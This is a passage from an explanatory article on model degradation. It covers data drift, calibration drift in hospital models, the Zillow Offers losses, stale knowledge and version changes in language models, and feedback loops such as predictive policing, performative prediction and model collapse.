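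relative error = mean squared error after the delay / mean squared error at training time

The study reported degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. The figure is striking because the study excluded datasets with abrupt changes and required the models to predict well at first. But a model that got worse had not necessarily become useless.

Some models' errors stayed almost flat for several years, others grew steadily, and some rose sharply after a long period of good performance. One neural network began to fail after predicting accurately for a year, while a form of linear regression stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error hardly changed, but the gap between good and bad predictions widened. Part of that widening could occur without any decay in the model, because periods far apart may differ in how predictable they are.

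Vela and colleagues conclude that "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon that drift can trigger but not fully explain. That conclusion is too strong if drift means any change in P(x, y), because the expected error of a fixed model can't change unless P(x, y) does. The change may be too subtle to see in a graph of the outcome. Their comparison better supports the narrower claim that some models are much more sensitive than others to the same drift.

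Yao and colleagues studied more complex inputs. Wild-Time is a benchmark of six tasks in which a model trains on earlier data and takes a test on later data. The table compares ordinary training on new examples from the training period with its results on the later period:

| Task | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from US school yearbook photographs | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
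| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 0.909 | 0.729 |
| Subject of a news story from its headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The paper's summary gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the table average about 11.5 percentage points, or 15% of the original scores. Neither figure is a typical rate of decay, because Yao and colleagues chose only datasets on which performance fell substantially. The tests also cover different lengths of time after the training period, with more than 40 years for the yearbook test and only two for the satellite test.

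The hospital results are the hardest to interpret. The AUC for predicting deaths in the later period had a standard deviation of 0.09 across three training runs, so chance in training made a large difference. US hospitals also switched to a new system of diagnosis codes in October 2015, during the test period. The models used these codes as inputs, so some of the decline may come from the new codes rather than from changes in the patients.

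Models trained on the yearbook photographs from before 1970 did better on some years in the 1990s than on some in the 1980s, so performance did not always decline steadily over time.

None of the 13 training methods in the comparison was consistently better than ordinary training. One of them, a version of group DRO with time periods as the groups, raised the AUC for deaths to 0.769 but lowered accuracy on research papers to 39.1%. A likely reason is that a model that does well in every past period can still do poorly in a future period unlike any of them.

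Both studies deliberately excluded sudden changes, so their figures are of little use for predicting how a pandemic or a new law would affect a model.

### Hospital models whose probabilities drift

A model can keep ranking patients correctly while its probabilities become wrong. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would develop sudden kidney damage in hospital. They trained the models on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2003 and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years.

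The AUC stayed around 0.75, but all seven models increasingly overestimated the risk, according to the summary in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. The share of patients with kidney damage fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. AUC doesn't reveal this kind of error because it depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

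If label shift had been the only change, the odds correction above would have lowered a predicted risk of 20% to about 16.5%, a modest difference. The patients had also become older, and more of them had cancer or diabetes, which we would expect to raise the risk of kidney damage. Yet the rate fell, which suggests some concept drift, perhaps because hospitals got better at preventing kidney damage.

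The same review has a clearer case in EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its predictions moved in the opposite direction from the actual death rate:

| | Average predicted risk | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

Predicted risk rose because the patients looked riskier in their records, but fewer of them died. EuroSCORE overestimated deaths by a factor of 1.4 at the start and 2.7 at the end. Better surgery and care would explain this. So would more thorough recording of risk factors, which would make patients look sicker than similar patients had looked before.

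It isn't clear which models keep their calibration longest. Davis's later paper, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found that random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks drifted less than regressions when predicting both kidney damage and deaths. But a recent review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept its calibration and models based on decision trees did worse. The studies covered different hospitals, patients and outcomes, so neither result establishes a general rule.

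### Recent tests on newer systems

Newer studies still mostly test models on stored records, which shows how a model would have performed but not how staff would have used it. In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, researchers fine-tuned language models on radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022. Over those years, the patients' ages, the share of patients with fractures, the length and vocabulary of the reports, and the software versions all changed.

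F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. With standard fine-tuning, Google's small Gemma-3-1B model averaged an F1 of 0.615 across 90-day windows, with a standard deviation of 0.100 between windows. The larger Gemma-3-4B averaged 0.871, with a standard deviation of 0.062. A modified fine-tuning method raised both averages and reduced the variation. But F1 partly depends on how common fractures are, so it can vary between windows even if the model recognises fractures equally well in all of them.

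Kidney-damage models have also improved since Davis's study. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a systematic review, includes an intensive-care model whose AUC stayed above 0.80 in tests on later patients and at other sites. This is encouraging, but AUC does not measure calibration, which was the main problem in Davis's study. The review cites earlier research showing that studies of such models seldom reported calibration.

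Moving a model to a different hospital can have the same effect as a change over time. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a model predicted which thyroid cancers would resist radioactive iodine treatment. At a second hospital, its AUC was close to 0.90, but only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted.

### Why some models decay faster than others

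Some models decay faster than others, most obviously because the relationships they learned change at different rates. A broken bone looks much the same on an X-ray as it did ten years ago, while the words in news headlines change with events. But a model that detects fractures can still decay if it relies on a shortcut, such as the marks a scanner leaves on its images, and the hospital buys a new scanner.

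Models also differ in how they handle inputs outside their training range. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a share price higher than any it trained on. If prices keep rising, its errors will grow. A linear model can continue the trend, so its errors may stay small. It will do worse if the trend changes, because it will still follow the old one.

The further ahead a model predicts, the more time conditions have to change and make the prediction wrong. An estimate of what a house is worth today can use this week's sales, but an estimate of its price in six months also depends on an assumption about how the market will change by then.

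How much a model appears to decay also depends on the measure. Over nine years, the kidney-damage models' AUC hardly fell, but their calibration clearly worsened. Language models also decay in another way, as facts they memorised become outdated (see the next section).

### When drift does no harm

Drift matters only if it changes a decision or makes one worse. Vela and colleagues found that some models' errors stayed almost the same for years, even though patient numbers trended downward or the weather varied strongly with the seasons. The inputs had changed, but the models still predicted well in the new range.

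Covariate shift can even help. If the site with 20% night footage installs better lighting and its night images become as easy as daytime ones, accuracy rises from 87% to 96%.

Miscalibrated probabilities may also be harmless, depending on how people use them. If nurses visit the 50 patients with the highest risk scores each day, doubling every score doesn't change whom they visit. But if they visit everyone with a score above 10%, doubling the scores adds patients whose real risk is between 5% and 10%.

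Decision curve analysis is a way to measure whether such errors matter. It compares the benefit of correct alarms with the cost of false ones:

net benefit = (correct alarms / n) − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the lowest risk at which the doctor would act. Acting at 10% means that nine false alarms are an acceptable price for one correct alarm, so each false alarm costs a ninth of a correct one. In the earlier example, when the disease became rarer, the test's positive predictive value fell to 15%. Its net benefit was:

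90/10,000 − (495/10,000) × (1/9) = 0.0035

This is far below the 0.085 at the higher prevalence but still above zero, the net benefit of never acting. A doctor who needed at least a 20% risk to act would get a negative net benefit and would do better to ignore the alarms.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) applied this method to models for kidney damage, sepsis and delirium. The AUC stayed stable over the years. Calibration shifted for some uses of the sepsis and delirium models, but this did not affect the models' clinical usefulness. Retraining in response to the shift would have been unnecessary in those cases.

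### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow Offers is the best-known business failure that people attribute to drift. Zillow, a US property website, started the service in 2018 to buy homes from their owners, renovate them and resell them at a profit. On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the next quarter.

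On the earnings call that day, Zillow blamed its forecasts, saying the business depended on predicting home prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to keep its average result within two percentage points of breaking even. Instead, it made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Chief executive Rich Barton said the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", as quoted in Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). He pointed to the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices.

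This is a plausible case of concept drift. The same house would sell six months later for a different price than earlier data suggested. Large errors in both directions are also consistent with this, since a model that has learned from a slow market will predict too little when prices rise quickly and, once it has adjusted to the boom, too much when the market slows.

Investors who sued the company gave a different account, summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024). They alleged that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. Under this programme, managers allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and the number of purchases more than doubled in one quarter. If this is true, Zillow could have overpaid even with accurate forecasts.

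If the alleged increases were typically near the maximum, they could explain a loss of 5% to 7% on each home. They can't explain all of the 11 to 13 percentage point change between the second and fourth quarters. Some of that change must have come from the market, costs or forecast errors.

Slow renovations, which both sides agree were a problem, are another possible cause. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter but sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The company blamed the delays on shortages of labour and supplies and on its own planning. The investors alleged that it had also cut contractors' pay and workload, so that many turned down its jobs. Homes that waited longer for sale cost more to hold and were more exposed to a fall in prices.

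Zillow's errors may also have been worse on the homes it bought than on homes in general. Suppose a model values half of all homes 5% too high and half 5% too low, so its average error is zero. If 15% of the owners with high offers accept and only 5% of those with low offers do, the company overpays by 2.5% on average. Economists call this adverse selection. In this example one owner in ten accepts, about the share of serious sellers that Zillow said it had bought from.

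Before Zillow's losses, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) had pointed out in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* that homes are hard to price and that sellers may know things a buyer doesn't. Their data covered 2013 to 2018, before the pandemic. Amit Seru, one of the four economists, was not surprised by Zillow's failure, according to Stanford's business school, where he teaches. Companies like Zillow have to make offers quickly to attract sellers, which makes it harder to value each home accurately. This weakness exists from a model's first day, even without drift.

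The published results can't separate these explanations, because the profit or loss on a home depends on the forecast, any increase by managers, and the costs of renovation and delay. A better test would compare the algorithm's original forecasts with later sale prices, both for homes Zillow bought and for those whose owners refused its offer. Errors that grew over time in both groups would be evidence of drift. If the errors were large only for the homes Zillow bought, adverse selection would be the better explanation.

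The lawsuit is unlikely to settle why Zillow's pricing model failed. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports that an appeals court wrote that Zillow's earlier statements may have hidden how the model "misfired", but the court was deciding whether investors could sue as a group. Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, reports that Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to end the case without admitting wrongdoing, and that the agreement still needed a judge's approval.

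## How language models go out of date

A language model usually goes out of date because facts it learned have changed, such as who runs a company or which exposure limit a regulator enforces. The predictive models in the previous section instead go out of date when the relation they learned between inputs and outcomes stops holding.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. Post-training and testing take months, so a model is already somewhat out of date at release, and it may stay in use for years. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives GPT-5's reported cutoff as September 2024. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 and plans to shut it down for developers in December 2026, about 26 months after the cutoff. If 1% of the facts in a subject changed each month, 77% (0.99^26) would still hold after 26 months.

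### Why the effective cutoff differs from the stated one

A developer usually states one date, but the training text is a mixture of old and new pages. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. They collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on every version:

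perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

Perplexity is low when a text closely resembles what the model has learned, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

The training data of one open model, RedPajamas, included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but the model best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its training data were versions from before 2023. Many of these older versions came from web crawls, and even a new crawl contains old pages and old copies of Wikipedia on other sites. Developers' software for removing duplicates often misses copies with small differences, such as new citation numbers.

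Adding one up-to-date copy may therefore have little effect. Models trained on another collection, the Pile, did match its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, because the Pile's creators had deliberately included that copy three times. When developers removed the duplicates, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

These models are old, and developers may now be better at filtering out old pages. More recent studies test models on dated events, which also works when the training data are secret. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked each model 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, had another model grade the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for event dates at which scores suddenly dropped. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Someone who knew only Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025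 would expect the second drop but not the first.

They suggest that the two drops may reflect separate phases of training. Recent events are also harder to learn because fewer people have written about them yet. This can't be the whole explanation, since xAI's Grok 4 scored about 1.7 up to late 2024. Some of Claude's first drop may come from reluctance to answer rather than ignorance, because its refusals rose from 29% to 47%.

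For some models, Anthropic has published both the date its training data ends and the date through which the model's knowledge is most reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January 2025.

### Measured cutoffs of recent models

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts high, slopes down and then stays low. The boundary in the table is the first month at the low level.

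| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | none | April 2025 |

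GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have known some facts from after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also found that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, so that date can be too early as well as too late.

Accuracy also declines gradually, which a single month doesn't show. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before the boundary. The boundary was March 2026 for questions about market movements, June for industries and August for economic policy. These dates are estimates. When the team repeated the analysis on resampled questions, most of Haiku 4.5's boundaries fell between July 2024 and April 2025.

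A cutoff also doesn't mean that the model knows most of what happened before it. Haiku 4.5 answered 37.0% of the questions about January 2025 correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is:

k + (1 − k) × 0.25

An accuracy of 37% implies that it knew about 16% of these fairly obscure facts. In February 2025, its accuracy fell to 27.2%, which implies that it knew about 3%.

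### How a stale model fails

The consistency check described in an earlier section works because a model's answers often vary between attempts when it lacks a fact. The check is much less useful for outdated facts. If the training text names a company's former chief executive ten thousand times, the model will give that name every time, with high confidence.

Models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their cutoff. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, which told models to admit when they didn't know, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about the period after the last drop in its knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%, and its average score was 0.19 out of 2. Its knowledge dropped off in September 2023, but the paper lists OpenAI's stated cutoff as July 2024, so users who relied on that date would have thought its knowledge was ten months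 more recent than it was.

Li and colleagues asked models for companies' quarterly earnings per share and required them to give a number. GPT-5.6 Sol came close enough on 87% of questions about results published before its knowledge began to decline, and on 31% of questions about results published after its knowledge boundary. An older model that had no knowledge of either period did about nine points worse on the later questions, so they were somewhat harder. Subtracting that difference reduces GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 56 points to 47.

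Outdated answers are more dangerous when the user doesn't realise that the correct answer depends on the date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model cited older, less protective US standards and didn't mention that the EU had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024. Jurisdiction is part of the problem, since an EU limit doesn't bind an American factory, but a European employer who followed the advice could have left workers above the legal limit.

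Software changes cause a similar problem for models that write code. Many programs that call a language model set its `temperature`, which controls how random the output is. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists this setting as removed from the October 2026 version of its API, the interface other programs use to call its models. Requests that include the setting now fail. A coding assistant trained on older examples will probably keep including it unless it has the new documentation.

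A model also has no clock, so it has to infer today's date unless the product puts it in the system prompt. Most of its training text comes from earlier years, so the date it infers can be too early. If a user asks in November 2026 for the age of somebody born in March 1990, a model that uses 2024 as the current year will answer 34 instead of 36. A model's answer about its own training cutoff is no more reliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff. The model may have been repeating text about the first ChatGPT models, whose cutoff was widely quoted as September 2021.

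### Refreshing knowledge with search

The usual remedy is to let the model search the web or a document collection and answer from what it finds, which can work well. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on emerging news for 14 days and found an average accuracy of 88.1% over 12,600 answers. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong about once in 22 questions and GPT-5 about once in 7. The best search-based systems got only about 60% on a similar test in 2022. According to the paper, the newer results apply to favourable conditions, and people may stop checking a system that is right 95% of the time.

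Search can fail at several points. The model may not search at all if a question, such as one about lead in blood, doesn't seem to be about current events. The search may return an old page, or an old page and a new one that disagree, and many pages don't show a revision date.

The model may also trust its memory over a correct page. In the 2024 study *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models documents with deliberately altered facts. The models adopted the false information over their own correct answers more than 60% of the time, but less often when it was further from the truth. This tendency helps against errors, but a model can't easily tell an absurd claim from surprising news. If a company's share price has fallen by 90% since the cutoff, the correct figure may look like a mistake.

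### Changing the model's parameters

Fine-tuning on new facts puts them into the model itself, so it doesn't need to search for them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a model on question sets that contained different shares of facts it didn't already know. But the model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before.

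A likely reason is that each unfamiliar example teaches the model a new fact but also trains it to state things its existing knowledge doesn't support. Stopping training early reduced the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. The experiment used short factual questions, so its results may not apply to other kinds of further training. Training on many documents about each new fact, mixed with older text, may work better.

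Editing methods try to change one fact at a time. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which finds a layer of the network that helps recall a fact and alters its parameters so that the model gives a new answer. If an engineer changes the name of a country's prime minister, the model should also change its answers about the prime minister's party and spouse. Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that editing methods often failed to make such related changes. Large numbers of edits can also interfere with one another, so editing is better suited to a few urgent corrections than to a year's worth of updates.

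Training a new model updates the most facts at once, but it is expensive and takes months, so the model is already out of date when it is released. Its training text also still contains old pages with outdated facts. Replacing the old model changes much more than the facts, which can break products that worked well with it.

### When the provider changes the model

A model becomes stale when the world changes and the model isn't updated. Sometimes the provider does update the model, and a customer's existing prompts and tests no longer suit it. In both cases, the customer sees a product that used to work. Comparing the model's current answers to old test questions with saved ones helps to tell the two apart, since an unchanged model should still answer in roughly the same way.

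*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the study, the researchers asked both models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the study's test were prime. They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". A test with only primes would therefore make the March version look skilled and the June version look much worse. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the study was not evidence of lost capability.

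Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version classified about 99% of the numbers as composite.

The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with small factors, whereas the revised test drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of those are even or end in 5. A model that checked only the last digit and called every other number prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right:

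(100% + 67%) / 2 ≈ 84%

This is almost exactly the March score. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this rule, but a model could score 84% with hardly any ability to test for primes. The June version mostly skipped even this simple check. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

The objection holds, but the change still mattered to customers. The June version also added extra text around its code, so programs that ran its output directly would fail even if the code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a change in behaviour can break a product as badly as a loss of ability.

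### Newer measurements of version changes

An update can improve a model on average and still make it fail on questions it used to answer correctly. If a new version corrects 8% of answers and makes 3% wrong, its accuracy rises by five points, but a customer whose product depends on the 3% is worse off. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify the newly wrong answers. The best signal depended on the task, and none worked on every task.

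The direction of change is also hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of versions of models that grade essays. The newer version was stricter or more lenient than the older one in every pair. The agreement score, where 1 is perfect, rose by 0.03 to 0.06 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. A school that updated its grading model halfway through marking could give two equally good essays different grades.

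Chatbots sometimes change without getting a new version name. In October 2025, researchers repeatedly asked the web version of Grok 4 to assess a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science, and it gave scores between 10 and 92, according to *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026). Two weeks later, its scores were between 70 and 75. The average score through the API stayed at 24.8, which suggests that xAI had changed something specific to the website, perhaps its system prompt.

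*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) ran the same questions every day. On several days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its other answers changed only on those days. Users may have been getting a different model or different instructions.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheaper way to look for such changes. Researchers requested a single token from each of 189 API services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities behind it, which can shift even when the visible answer doesn't. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. All but three involved models with public parameters, which customers might expect to be more stable. The method doesn't show whether a change made the answers worse, or whether it came from the model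 or the software that runs it.

### Version pinning and forced retirement

Customers can avoid many of these surprises by pinning a version, which means requesting a fixed copy of the model instead of the newest one. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each full model name refers to one set of parameters that never changes. Some older models also have short names that point to the latest copy, so a customer who used a short name could get an update without asking for it. Pinning doesn't freeze the safety filters and other software around the model, and Anthropic says updates to these sometimes cause small differences in behaviour.

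Pinning also preserves the model's outdated knowledge, and it works only until the provider retires the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. On 30 September 2026, a year after releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, it announced the model's retirement, which took effect on 30 November. Requests to a retired model fail, so if a customer misses the notice, their product breaks.

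OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised ones and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster schedule. Yet on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027.

Customers who have fine-tuned a model have a harder problem, because their version disappears with the original. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. They may have to reproduce their model's behaviour with prompts or move to another provider. Customers who run a model with public parameters on their own computers can keep it as long as they like, but they have to update its knowledge themselves.

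Both companies advise customers to test the replacement on their own tasks before switching. The notice period is the last chance to compare the two models, because after the shutdown engineers can no longer run a failed input through the old one to check whether the switch caused the failure.

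## When a model's outputs shape its next training data

The previous two sections mostly covered changes in the world that the model didn't cause. But a model's outputs can also change the data that it or a later model trains on, creating a feedback loop. A prediction can influence what happens or which results people record. Text and images from one model can end up in another's training set. Developers can also reuse outputs as training data when those outputs contain a habit they accidentally rewarded.

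### Police patrols that confirm their own forecasts

Some police forces use software to forecast where crime will happen and send officers there. The officers record the crimes they find, and those records feed the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn starts with one ball for each past incident, in a different colour for each area.
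2. Each day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area with that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The area without a patrol adds nothing to the urn, however much crime it has. If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should divide the days equally between them, but the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the 11% rate.

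This shift can take a very long time when the rates are this close. If the urn starts with several hundred balls of each colour, it has to grow to about 1,500 times its original size before the second area gets two-thirds of the patrols. The shift happens faster when the rates differ more. The team also simulated drug crime in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, and gradually removed old balls from the urn. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated crime would have sent them to the busier area 56.7% of the time. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending the officer there every day.

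Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct share. This assumes that residents in both areas report crime at its true rate, which is doubtful.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards a larger share of the records from heavily patrolled areas. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but an officer spends 900 days in one and 100 in the other. If the officer records a crime on 10% of days, the records show 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. If the software keeps 10% of the first area's records and 90% of the second's, it has nine from each. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, forecasts varied widely between runs without this correction. With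 it, they stayed near the correct ratio, though they were still noisy. The correction can't fix records biased for other reasons, such as officers overlooking offences in one area that they would record in the other.

Lenders and employers have the same problem with missing outcomes. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If its model wrongly rejects a group, the bank gets no new data that would correct the mistake.

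### Performative prediction

A prediction can also influence the outcome it is meant to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model, so the paper writes D(θ) for the cases that result when people act on a model with parameters θ. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

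performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on cases from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model again. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is scored on the data it would itself produce.

The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin, which works equally well as a loan. Suppose half the applicants are risky and would default 60% of the time if the bank treated everyone alike. Each percentage point by which the model's prediction exceeds 50% raises the interest rate enough to add 0.3 points to the default rate:

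default rate = 60% + 0.3 × (predicted rate − 50%)

For the other half, the safe applicants, the numbers are a mirror image around 50%.

| Model | Prediction for risky applicants | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the bank used any predictions | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

If the bank keeps retraining, its prediction rises from 60% to 63%, then 63.9%, and settles at 64.3%. The optimal model has a smaller error than the stable model because its exaggerated predictions cause risky borrowers to default more often, which makes defaults easier to predict. "Optimal" therefore refers only to prediction error. Risky borrowers would default less often with the stable model, and less often still with equal interest rates. The order is reversed for safe borrowers, who would default least often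 with the optimal model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped) and the data don't change too much when the model changes. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, a navigation app that sent every driver to whichever road was empty yesterday could switch between two roads forever. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can be far apart in general.

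*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one that can't be refuted by the data it brings about. The bank's stable model is perfectly calibrated, so it would pass a calibration check even though the bank's prices cause 4.3 percentage points of the defaults. To measure that effect, the bank could charge some randomly chosen applicants an interest rate unrelated to the model's prediction for them.

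### Model collapse

When generative models train on the outputs of earlier generative models, their own outputs can get worse with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, in which models lose information about rare cases, from a late stage, in which their outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. They attribute the errors to finite samples, models that may be too simple to represent the data, and training that may not find the best parameters.

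Rare cases can disappear from training data simply because each sample is finite. Suppose 1 in 10,000 sentences mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 10,000 sentences for the next training set. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, and if so, no later model in the chain can learn about it.

The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a Gaussian, or bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from one and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Then draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. If m is the sample's mean, the fitted variance is:

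(1/100) × [(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (x₁₀₀ − m)²]

A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average 99/100 of the previous variance. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%.

Most chains end with less variance than the average, because a few that keep a high variance pull the average up. The median chain keeps only about 13% of its original variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the individual chain is what matters, since developers train one series of models and can't average over many.

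Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the average loss of variance, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because random changes multiply from one generation to the next, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance.

Larger samples slow the process greatly. With a million numbers per generation, the expected loss is one part in a million. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that a Gaussian's spread falls to about zero after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation. It also found that the time before a chain forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text.

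Shumailov's team then tested a language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and so on. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text (lower is better). Later models trained without any original data were 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, later models were only slightly worse. Later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

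The outputs were often repetitive, so the team penalised repetition, but this made the models worse. But the models generated text with beam search, which favours highly probable continuations and so probably narrowed the text before any retraining. On the other hand, every generation started from a model already trained on human writing, which may have limited the damage.

### What happens when developers keep the original data

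Developers usually keep their old data after training a model, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of building each new training set. One replaced the old data with the latest model's outputs, and the other added those outputs to all the data collected so far.

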